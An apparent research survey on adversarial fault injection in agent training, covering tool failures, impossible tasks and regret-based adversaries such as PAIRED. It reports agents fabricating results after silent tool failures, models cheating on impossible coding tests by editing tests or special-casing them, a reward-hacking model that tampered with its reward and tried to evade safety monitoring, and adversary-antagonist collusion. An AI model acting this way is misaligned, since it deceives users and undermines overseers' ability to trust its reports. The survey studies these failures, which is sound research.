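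Kaynar and colleagues found that, with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. Most fabrications began when the agent accepted incomplete or corrupted data at first sight, which the paper calls silent ingestion. In 554 of the 609 runs where a persistent fault fired, the agent repeated the call at most once. To check that the content of the response was responsible, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, and an explicit denial led to it in 16.0%.

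Instructing the agent never to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but the rate on truncated data stayed at around 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing doesn't realize it is inventing values. A monitoring model that compared answers with recorded tool outputs did better, cutting fabrication to 10.8% and raising correct recovery to 56.3%, though it was also least effective on truncated data.

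Their permission fault also shows how much a fault's recoverability depends on the environment's rules. The researchers normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When they lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Whether the fault was recoverable in practice therefore also depended on the agent.

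Coding tasks raise a different problem, because an agent can often pass the tests without solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in established coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the larger software tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value. When the researchers let the agent end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

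Such rates depend heavily on definitions, and also on the prompt. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered the rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special prompt and on 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt lowered its rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised the older Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

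Newer models may be better at staying within their authorised scope when a task is impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds that scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The figures come from the developer's own launch announcement, and a rate of zero on one test is weak evidence about other kinds of impossible task.

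### What training on such tasks can cause

An unsolvable task with no credit for stopping produces empty groups and teaches nothing if the checker is perfect, but it can teach the agent to cheat if the agent can fool the checker. Suppose the exchange task's checker read only the agent's last message and not the shop's database. After fault B, seven attempts honestly report that the order failed and score 0, and one falsely claims that the exchange is complete and scores 1. The false claim gets an advantage of +2.65, and each honest report gets −0.38. Honest attempts can't succeed, so false confirmations are the only behaviour that training can reinforce. Training can reinforce lucky guesses in the same way on questions with a few fixed answers.

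Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case of this sort. Anthropic ran an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's reinforcement learning. The clearest concern was that the model tended to state final answers with more confidence than its private reasoning supported. In one visual puzzle, the model couldn't make out the figure, guessed "B" because the puzzle looked familiar, and then presented the guess as the result of an analysis. The review also found some cases of invented program output and file contents. It doesn't establish that training, or impossible tasks in particular, caused the behaviour.

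*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports causal evidence that a high rate of reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to succeed. The trained model tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its training tasks were hackable rather than impossible, so the result matters here only if unrecoverable faults lead an agent to exploit a weak checker.

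Training on unsolvable tasks can also make a model more honest about failure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some of the tasks had disabled tools or tools that returned error codes. In the evaluation with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of the new model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. For coding tasks, the rates were 17% and 47%.

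The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the training. A model that gave up too readily would also score well on these measures, because giving up honestly isn't deceptive. The improvement also didn't extend to every impossible task. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3 when it had no option to flag the problem.

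### Why leaving them all out creates a gap

An agent trained only on recoverable faults learns that persistence always works, which is false in deployment. In the stress-test mix that Iannillo and colleagues drew from bug reports, 91.3% of faults were permanent, and an agent can't overcome a permanent fault when it has no alternative tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, reports that silent failures can arise anywhere in the chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool, so a developer can't remove them just by choosing reliable tools. Adding impossible episodes to training helps only if they are scored properly. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues include an impossible scenario in their set, but it carries no reward, so it can't teach the agent to stop.

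A sensible curriculum therefore includes some unrecoverable faults, with a reward for stopping that depends on what the agent checked first. The developer should set the number of these faults, because an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures has an incentive to choose them. If a correct stop after fault B earns 0.5 and a full recovery from C earns 1, even a well-trained agent loses half the reward in every episode with B, so the adversary will keep choosing B. Giving the full 1 for a correct stop removes that incentive, but it also makes it more important to judge correctly which stops deserve the reward.

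## Why an adversary rewarded for failure strikes at final and irreversible steps

Fault B hits the exchange task just after the agent has cancelled the old order, which no later call can undo. One argument holds that an adversary rewarded for failure will end up at moments like this in almost any task:

1. The adversary earns its reward when the protagonist fails.
2. It can choose when the fault occurs.
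3. The protagonist's chance of recovering differs from moment to moment, and it is lowest where options have closed, at the end of a task or after an irreversible action.
4. Training therefore moves the adversary towards those moments.

Premises 1 and 2 are true whenever a developer builds a minimax adversary, which is rewarded for lowering the agent's return, and lets it choose the step at which it strikes. Premise 3 is true for only some tasks.

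### How the reward moves the adversary

Suppose the adversary at first chooses faults A, B and C equally often, so that the protagonist fails in 60% of episodes on average. If training compares each fault's failure rate with that average, B is 40 points above it, C is 10 points above and A is 50 points below, so the adversary initially learns to choose B and C more often. But the average rises as B's share grows. Once B makes up half of the choices and C is chosen at least as often as A, the average is at least 70%, which is C's own failure rate. As the average rises past that, training discourages C too.

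This happens even if the adversary has no information that B is unrecoverable, as long as it has tried B. In the PAIRED experiments described in the next section, minimax adversaries that designed mazes or disturbed a simulated hopping robot also left the agent little to learn from.

### Whether a later fault leaves fewer spare calls

Spare calls are the calls an agent has left minus the calls the task still needs. Before the first call of the exchange task, the agent has ten calls left and needs six. Before the last, it has five left and needs one. It has four spare calls both times, so a late fault in a clean run leaves as many spare calls as an early one.

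A small model shows what those spare calls are worth. Suppose each attempt to recover from a fault costs 2 spare calls and succeeds half the time. With *s* spare calls, the agent can afford *s*/2 attempts, rounded down, so

Pr(recovery) = 1 − (½)^⌊*s*/2⌋

The chance of recovery is 75% with 4 spare calls, 50% with 2 and 0% with 1.

Agents waste calls on ordinary mistakes, so they tend to have fewer to spare late in an episode, and a late fault is more likely to be unrecoverable when it arrives. That alone doesn't reward the adversary for waiting, because an agent that meets an early fault still has its ordinary mistakes ahead of it. Suppose the agent will waste one call at step 3. If the fault comes at step 5, the agent has 3 spare calls, enough for one recovery attempt, and recovers half the time. If the fault comes at step 1, the agent has 4 spare calls, enough for two attempts, and recovers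 75% of the time. But in a third of those recoveries it needed both attempts and has no spare call left for the mistake at step 3. It finishes the task in 50% of episodes either way. In this model, the task succeeds only if wasted calls and recovery calls total 4 or fewer, in any order.

The adversary benefits from waiting if it can disturb only some episodes, because it can save its faults for runs in which the agent has already wasted three calls and has too few left for even one more attempt.

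Kraishan reports that, compared with a clean run, a timeout added 0.53 steps on average and a corrupted response 0.56. A missing tool added 1.47 and a renamed parameter 1.85, because the agent had to rebuild its plan. The model's figure of 2 calls per fault is therefore roughly right for faults that force a new plan and too high for timeouts. The averages probably understate the steps needed to recover, since a run that has reached the step limit can't use any more. Without a fault, 23.2% of runs reached the limit, and with one, between 24.8% and 31.7% did.

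Robotics researchers have to allow for the same effect. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. To find the point of no return in a failed run, it restores the simulator to an earlier state, continues the run four times from there and counts the successes. It excludes any point of no return after step 420 of 520, because a continuation that starts that late may fail simply by running out of steps.

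### Commitments that close off routes

Irreversible actions give the adversary a better reason to wait, but only in some tasks. In the shop as described so far, a permanent failure of the ordering tool makes the task impossible no matter when the failure starts, because no other tool can place the order. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the adversary gains nothing by waiting until after the cancellation, even though the customer then loses the old order as well. The adversary would gain from waiting if the reward also scored the customer's final position.

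The cancellation affects success itself when it removes another way to complete the task. Suppose the shop also had a tool that swaps an existing order for a new one in a single call. An agent that learned at step 3 that ordering was down could use the swap instead. After step 4 there is no order left to swap, so the same failure makes the task impossible.

*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a commitment from the effect of lost time. A teacher model continues several times from a state in which an agent has made an error, then makes several attempts with the error rolled back and the same remaining budget. If the teacher succeeds in at most a quarter of the continuations but at least half of the rolled-back attempts, the paper labels the state irreversible but avoidable. A shortage of steps would hurt both sets of attempts, so the gap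 between them reflects the error itself. In the shop with the swap tool, the cancellation before a failed order would get this label, but in the original shop it wouldn't, because rolling back the cancellation doesn't repair the ordering tool.

A fault can also do the most damage just before the commitment. Suppose the reservation at step 3 fails but the tool reports success, and another customer then buys the last replacement. The agent, believing it has a reservation, cancels the old order. The agent could still have recovered when the adversary caused the fault, but its own cancellation made the failure irreversible.

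### Faults on the closing call

An explicit error on the closing call isn't especially harmful in the exchange task. If the confirmation times out at the sixth call, the agent has four calls left to send it again. But the agent cannot respond if the call itself ends the episode, as a "submit" button might, or uses the last permitted step.

A silent fault on the closing call is more dangerous. After an earlier fault, as He and colleagues point out, later calls may reveal the true state of the data. After the closing call, there are none unless the agent makes an extra check. If the tool reports that it sent the confirmation when it didn't, the agent has four spare calls and no sign that it needs them.

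Late errors may also be harder to repair even when nothing irreversible has happened. *AndroidFlux* (2026) compared two remedies for mistakes by agents that operate mobile phones. One rewound the agent to just before its error and let it try again. The other left the error in place and supplied one correct recovery action. Across 312 episodes, rewinding gained 8.76 percentage points for early errors and 3.41 for late ones, while the supplied action was nearly useless for early errors and gained 5.86 points for late ones. The pattern held for 17 of 18 models and among runs of similar length. The paper attributes it to the long history that precedes a late mistake, which tends to make a second attempt go no better than the first.

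### The case for striking early

An early fault can spoil more of the task. If the order lookup at step 1 returns somebody else's order, every later call acts on the wrong record, including the cancellation.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied how errors spread through 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They used labels marking each step as correct or incorrect, and a judge model classified each mistake as a root fault (a new error) or a consequence of an earlier one. Root faults made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, agents failed the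 task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

These figures suggest that an early fault can do great harm, but they don't show that one wrong step leads to another until the run ends. If each step depended only on the one before, streaks of wrong steps would average about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, in runs that average around 30 steps. More often, the agent seems to continue sensibly from a false belief or a damaged file. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the last step looked correct on its own.

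The mistakes were also the agents' own, not injected faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence on error chains has a further problem: hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout, so errors would cluster even if none caused another. The classification of root faults is also uncertain, since two judge models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

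How much an early mistake matters seems to depend on the feedback the agent gets afterwards. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, and they had less feedback to guide repairs. An adversary facing software-engineering agents would gain little from an early fault that the tests are sure to catch.

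Planted instructions, which try to divert an agent from its task, also work better early. *ToolHazard* (2026) placed them at the earliest point the attacker could reach, the second earliest or a random one, and earlier placement consistently led to more successful attacks. It measured successful attacks rather than failed tasks, so the result only partly applies to tool faults, but it is still evidence against a general rule that late strikes are worst.

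### Damage that outlasts its cause

A fault can leave the agent in a worse position even after it ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulated robot arms. They altered the robot's camera views with a small image patch optimised to mislead its control model. They then removed the patch at a chosen moment and let the same model continue with clean images.

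For comparison, they ran the same episodes with a patch of random content, and again with movement errors as large as those the adversarial patch had caused but always in one fixed direction. Every version resumed at the same point with the same number of steps left. The table gives the share of episodes the robot then completed on a set of long tasks. A chunk is eight control steps, or 0.4 seconds, and chunks are counted from when the patch first measurably affects the robot's actions.

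| Disturbance removed | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

The optimised patch led the robot into positions from which it struggled to finish. A shortage of steps alone can't explain the gap, because the robot completed all of these episodes when undisturbed. Nor can the size of the errors, because the fixed-direction errors were just as large and did much less lasting harm.

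Yet the researchers found no irreversible damage. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps. They also tested only whether the same control model could finish the task, whereas a fault is recoverable if any strategy could. A better controller might therefore have recovered some of the 63.8% of episodes that failed. The patch was also present from the start of each episode, so the experiment shows how damage persists but not when an adversary would strike.

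Tool faults can leave the same kind of damage. A timeout that clears may leave the shop's data unchanged, but a single false response can lead the agent to cancel an order, and the order stays cancelled after the tool returns correct responses again. A quick response to the fault also matters. Wu and colleagues trained an add-on to help the robot cope while the patch was still in view. On the long tasks, it raised completion from 7.7% to 47.4% when switched on one chunk after onset, but only to 20.5% when switched on after five.

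### Timed attacks on game-playing agents

Work on the timing of attacks began with agents that play video games. An early method disturbed every image the agent saw. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that most of these disturbances were unnecessary, and proposed to attack only when

max *π*(*s*, *a*) − min *π*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *β*

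Here *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the maximum and minimum are taken over its possible actions, and *β* is a threshold the attacker sets. A wide gap between the maximum and minimum means the agent strongly prefers one action, which suggests the choice matters. In the table-tennis game Pong, a small disturbance as the ball neared the paddle made the agent move down instead of up and miss. The same kind of disturbance had no effect on the score when the ball was far away. Across five Atari games, the timed attack reduced the agents' reward as much as a constant attack while attacking a quarter as often.

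The gap measures only how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others at the current step. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) objects that this ignores what happens next. Its attack uses a model that predicts future states. At each step, it tries every short sequence of forced actions in the model and attacks only if one of them leads to a state far enough from the expected one. In a driving simulator, it did not attack at step 36 but did at step 64, when it predicted that the car would be well away from the centre of the road three steps later. Attacking one step was enough there, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. The paper reports that Lin's method needed about a quarter of all steps.

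Sun and colleagues also trained an adversary to find the critical moments from the reward alone, without building a prediction model for each task. It needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks. Of the older methods, this is the most similar to the learned adversaries used in agent training, and it supports the idea that training can find the critical moments.

Later attacks vary in when they strike. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some strike when the agent strongly prefers one action, to do the most damage, while others strike when its estimates of the available actions vary little, to avoid detection. When an adversary strikes therefore depends on its reward.

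These results support premise 3 only in part. Attacks do far more damage at some moments than at others, but in Pong a critical moment comes every time the ball reaches the paddle, and the last one isn't special. The attacks also disturbed the observations of agents that had already been trained, so the experiments don't show what an agent would learn from training against such attacks.

### Where a learned adversary strikes language-model agents

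The closest evidence to a direct measurement for language-model agents comes from Hashmi and colleagues, whose adversaries plant misleading notices in web forms, and it suggests that adversaries strike early. For the three adversaries saved during training, the median notice came at turns 2, 3 and 2 respectively, while undisturbed episodes averaged 7.41 actions. Kimi-K3, a larger model that they hadn't trained for the role, also struck at a median of turn 2 or 3, and it cut the untrained agent's completion rate from 74.89% to 23.00%.

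However, an early median strike turn is weak evidence that an adversary prefers to strike early. In these tests the adversary decided at each turn whether to strike or wait, and could strike only once. An adversary that struck at random, with a one-in-five chance at every turn, would strike in 79% of seven-turn episodes, at a median of turn 3. The three learned adversaries struck in 66.5% to 81.0% of episodes, so their timing looks much like chance.

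The training rules also favoured early steps. The adversary chose its step in advance, so it earned nothing if the agent never reached it. If the adversary gave no valid step number, the program used step 1. A minimax adversary that can watch the whole run would face neither pressure.

Early notices may also have caused failures by using up the agent's spare actions. Agents hit the limit of 12 actions in 3.7% of undisturbed episodes and in 13.0% to 17.3% of those against the learned adversaries, often because they repeated an entry or clicked a control that the notice had named. An adversary can therefore use up an agent's actions without waiting for the end of the task.

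Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for adversaries that break tools, so the claim that they would favour final and irreversible steps rests on the argument above and on results from games and simulated robots. The argument is most convincing for tasks where a commitment rules out an alternative, or where a silent fault can hit the last call.

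## Rewarding the adversary for regret

A minimax adversary favours fault B because impossible tasks give it the most reward. Rewarding the adversary for regret removes that incentive. Regret is the best achievable return in an environment minus the agent's return there, where return is the total reward from one episode. If the task is impossible and all failures score the same, the best achievable return equals the agent's, so the regret is zero.

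In the exchange task, the stronger agent's success rate can stand in for the best achievable return:

| Fault | Protagonist succeeds | Stronger agent succeeds | Minimax adversary earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 30% | 80% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An adversary rewarded for regret therefore picks C, from which the protagonist has the most to learn. The estimated regret of 0.5 is too low. Looking up the orders before acting always works after C, so the best achievable return is 1 and the true regret is 0.7. But developers can rarely work out the best strategy by hand, so they have to measure regret against another agent.

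### The three players in PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train that other agent alongside the protagonist. They call the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The developer supplies an environment with open settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and training repeats four steps:

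1. The adversary chooses the settings, which fixes one environment.
2. The protagonist and a second agent, the antagonist, each attempt that environment several times.
3. The training program estimates the regret from their returns.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The estimate is

regret ≈ (best return among the antagonist's attempts) − (average return of the protagonist's attempts)

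The adversary and the antagonist are on the same side, which keeps the tasks solvable. If the adversary walls off a maze's goal, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest when the antagonist reaches the goal and the protagonist doesn't.

According to Dennis and colleagues, using the antagonist's best attempt rather than its average reduces noise and gives the adversary more accurate credit for hard but solvable environments. In the exchange task, if the stronger agent attempts fault C eight times, it almost certainly succeeds at least once, so its best return is 1 and the estimate averages 0.7, which is the true regret. The estimates for A and B remain 0.1 and 0.

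Regret can also push the adversary towards easy tasks. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal earns more the sooner it gets there. The antagonist therefore scores highest in simple mazes, and the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill. Regret creates no such pressure in the exchange task, because a finished exchange earns 1 however many calls it takes.

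### What the theorems require

Regret comes from decision theory, which has several rules for choosing without knowing which situation one is in. Training on random environments corresponds to treating every situation as equally likely. Minimax training corresponds to choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. PAIRED approximates the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

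Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies, or rules for choosing an agent's actions. One policy earns 0 in both of two situations, and the other earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The first has the better worst case but much higher regret, because it can miss out on 100 points while the second can miss out on only 1. An agent trained only on the worst case may likewise learn to give up.

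Their first theorem describes when minimax regret avoids this. It has two conditions:

- Every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, so that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either class.
- Some single policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds wherever success is possible. Failing where success is possible gives a regret of at least the gap, while the policy that succeeds wherever it can always has a regret smaller than the gap. The minimax-regret policy's regret must therefore also stay below the gap, so it cannot fail where success is possible.

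The exchange task meets both conditions if a finished exchange earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The strategy of looking up the orders after a timeout completes the exchange after A, after C, and when the order never reached the shop. No strategy completes it after B. Partial credit of one sixth per step would break the condition on rewards, because the best failure would score 5/6, only 1/6 below success, while failures could differ from each other by as much as 5/6.

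Suppose the three players in the training game reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own policy alone, and the adversary and the antagonist also can't do better by changing theirs together. The second theorem shows that the protagonist's policy then minimises worst-case regret. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game.

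Without the assumption about joint changes, a weaker result holds. At equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, because otherwise it could gain by copying the antagonist. This guarantees little if the antagonist performs poorly. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium, so experiments are needed to show how close PAIRED comes to what the theorems describe.

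### Mazes and a hopping robot

In the main experiment, the adversary built mazes on a grid with 169 free squares, placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The agents saw only a small window of squares around them and had to explore. For comparison, the researchers trained a version with randomly placed blocks and a minimax version, which removed the antagonist and rewarded the adversary for lowering the protagonist's return. They tuned the shared settings equally for every method.

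They then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 attempts per method, 18% is nine solved attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The training mazes support the same conclusion. Only PAIRED's adversary kept lengthening the path to the goal without blocking it, and its protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than the other methods' agents did.

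Dennis and colleagues found a drawback to giving impossible tasks zero reward when they tried another way of building mazes. The adversary went through the squares one by one and placed the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. Protagonists trained this way solved mazes with an average path of about 2 squares, compared with about 15 for the standard version. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent learned anything and the regret stayed at zero. A regret adversary that starts among unsolvable tasks gets no signal about how to change them. A developer of tool faults should therefore make sure that a random choice from the adversary's menu is often recoverable.

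In the second experiment, the adversary applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step. The researchers raised its maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training rounds. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the protagonist's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also made the task harder but kept it feasible, and its protagonist coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction. The comparison puts minimax training at a disadvantage, because developers usually limit a minimax adversary's strength permanently, and the researchers lifted that limit.

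### Generated websites

A year later, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) took the first step towards software tasks in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, where an adversary built websites. The adversary chose the number of pages and then filled them from a stock of 40 elements, such as text boxes, menus, product displays and buttons. The agents read each page's structure and had to enter the right information in the right places. They received partial credit for each correct entry, a final reward of 1 or −1, and a small penalty for every step.

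Of the 40 elements, 26 were active, so adding one also added a matching item to the agent's instructions. A new box for a first name, for example, came with a first name to enter. The other 14 were mostly distractions. Matching the instructions to the page was a safeguard separate from regret that kept the adversary from requiring information the page had no place for.

Original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. One reason, according to Gur and colleagues, is that the two agents earned very similar rewards early in training, so the estimated regret was close to zero and told the adversary little. They made two changes. The first was to stop fixing which agent was the antagonist and to count whichever did better as the antagonist for that website. With one attempt each and returns *R*₁ and *R*₂, the adversary earns

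max(*R*₁, *R*₂) − ½(*R*₁ + *R*₂) = ½|*R*₁ − *R*₂|

The adversary's reward is never negative. If the agents' reward is pass or fail and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, their results differ in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, and the adversary earns ½ each time they do. Its average reward is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which also determines how much an agent can learn from a task. This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, so even two equally skilled agents steer the adversary away from trivial and impossible tasks.

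The second change was a budget, an extra term in the adversary's objective that pushed it to place fewer elements while the agents were failing and more once they succeeded. This helped with pages where both agents fail in much the same way, such as a crowded home page with a single correct button.

The researchers tested the agents on five kinds of website that the agents hadn't trained on, including login, payment and flight-booking pages, at four levels of difficulty. With both changes, the agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest level and outperformed agents trained on random websites or on a fixed schedule of rising difficulty. The budget also improved the original PAIRED. Because both changes helped, the results don't show that regret alone is enough to train agents on web tasks.

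The change of antagonist also contradicts the earlier work by Dennis and colleagues, who tried the same flexible choice on mazes and found that it did worse than a fixed antagonist. They attributed this to the loss of coordination between antagonist and adversary. The better choice may depend on how much the agents' returns differ early in training.

In both studies, the adversary set up everything except the torques on the robot before the agent's first action. The websites were confusing, but nothing on them failed partway through a booking.

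### Where the antagonist misleads

A regret estimate is accurate only if the antagonist is good. Suppose the antagonist in the exchange task always places the order again after a timeout at step 5. It never succeeds after fault C, because the customer ends up with two replacements. The protagonist succeeds 30% of the time, so the estimated regret is −0.3, and C looks less useful than fault B, which is hopeless. Some versions of PAIRED raise negative estimates to zero, which would give the adversary the same reward for B and C. Gur and colleagues point out that the adversary can't go on training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving.

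An antagonist that is much better than the protagonist can also cause trouble. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the adversary in a car-racing simulator settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, which the antagonist found easy after training on the same tracks with the same algorithm. High regret shows that there is something to learn, but the protagonist may not be able to learn it at its current ability. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *PACE*, that regret measures potential improvement and so tends to select environments beyond the agent's present ability.

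The antagonist can also earn its return by lying. If the checker reads only the agent's last message, an antagonist that falsely confirms the exchange after fault B scores 1, while an honest protagonist scores 0. The estimated regret is then 1, the highest of any fault, so the adversary goes back to choosing the impossible task. The regret estimate is therefore reliable only if neither agent can fool the checker.

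#### Collusion

The adversary and the antagonist share a reward, and they can exploit this if the adversary can tell the antagonist from the protagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that the PAIRED team tried a version in which the adversary changed a robot joint's resistance during the episode. Training failed. The adversary appeared to recognise which agent it was facing, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

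The researchers never established how the adversary did this. One conjecture is that the agents had begun to visit different states, so the adversary could guess from the current state which agent was acting. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that revealed its identity.

The same could happen with tool faults. An adversary that watches the calls could inject the harmless fault A when it recognises the antagonist and the fatal fault B when it recognises the protagonist. The estimated regret would be 1, twice the regret from giving both agents fault C under the stronger agent's figures, and the protagonist would again train on impossible tasks. In the published robot experiment, the adversary could not do this because it saw only the time step and both agents received the same torques.

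#### Noise and cost

Each agent's result depends partly on luck. With eight attempts by each agent, the difference between their average success rates after fault C is 0.5, give or take about 0.22 (one standard deviation). For fault A it is 0.1, give or take 0.11, so A will sometimes look worthless. Dennis and colleagues found that protagonists and antagonists trained on the plain reward for reaching the goal learned to solve more complex mazes than those trained on regret, probably because regret also varies with the other agent's luck. They still used regret-trained agents for the tests on unfamiliar mazes.

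An antagonist of the same size as the protagonist also doubles the number of episodes. One that uses four times as much compute per episode would take 80% of the total. That is a large share, but a minimax adversary that nearly always chooses fault B wastes an even larger one. Some of the antagonist's compute may also help train the protagonist, since its successful attempts show the protagonist what to do.

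### Regret that training cannot remove

Some regret comes from a lack of information rather than a lack of skill. Suppose the adversary can make the order lookup return a wrong size that the protagonist can't detect, as in the earlier example with two possible sizes. An agent that knew whether the record was right would always succeed, but the protagonist can guarantee a success rate of only ½, so no training can reliably bring its regret below ½.

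At first this fault competes with C, whose regret is also about ½ by the stronger agent's figures. Once the protagonist learns to look up its orders, its regret after C falls to 0, while the regret for the wrong size doesn't change. A regret-maximising adversary then keeps choosing the wrong size, and the protagonist learns nothing more. The zero reward for impossible tasks doesn't exclude this fault, because it isn't impossible in the way that B is. The first theorem doesn't help either, because no single policy succeeds in both cases.

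PAIRED would estimate a regret of about ½ here, which suggests that there is a skill to learn, although the antagonist only got lucky. An antagonist that guesses the size at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, so its best return is almost always 1, while a protagonist that guesses just as well averages ½. Comparing the two agents' averages would correctly give 0, but it would also bring back the underestimate of C. A developer could avoid both errors by comparing the protagonist with the best strategy that uses only what the agent can observe, as the earlier definition of recoverability does, but that strategy is usually unknown.

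### Replay and other repairs

One way to avoid the antagonist's problems is to do without it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) builds on Prioritized Level Replay, which generates environments at random and stores those that seem most useful for training. The agent spends part of its time on new random environments and the rest on stored ones. The paper also proves a bound on how much training on the random environments can worsen the agent's worst-case regret. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share *m* of the training comes from the environments with the highest regret, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *m*) of the best possible. The margin is 0.2 when *m* = 0.9, but it is 1 when *m* = 0.5, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

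They solve this by training on less data. In Robust PLR, the agent still attempts new random environments, but the program uses those attempts only to score the environments, and updates the agent only on attempts at stored ones. With random faults in the exchange task, the agent would still use calls on B when it came up, but the program wouldn't train it on the results.

The scores estimate regret from the agent's own history. One of them is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that environment minus the return its value estimate predicts. After fault B the highest return stays at 0, so B scores low. For A and C it becomes 1 after the first success. If all three faults are equally common, the predicted return at the first call is 0.4, so A and C both score 0.6 there. Averaging the score over the whole episode gives them different scores, because the prediction drops sharply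 after the timeout at step 5 and hardly at all after the one at the stock check.

This score undervalues a hard fault like C until the protagonist first succeeds after it. Before then, C scores no better than B, and three attempts in a row will all fail 34% of the time. An antagonist that already knows how to recover would show immediately that C is worth keeping.

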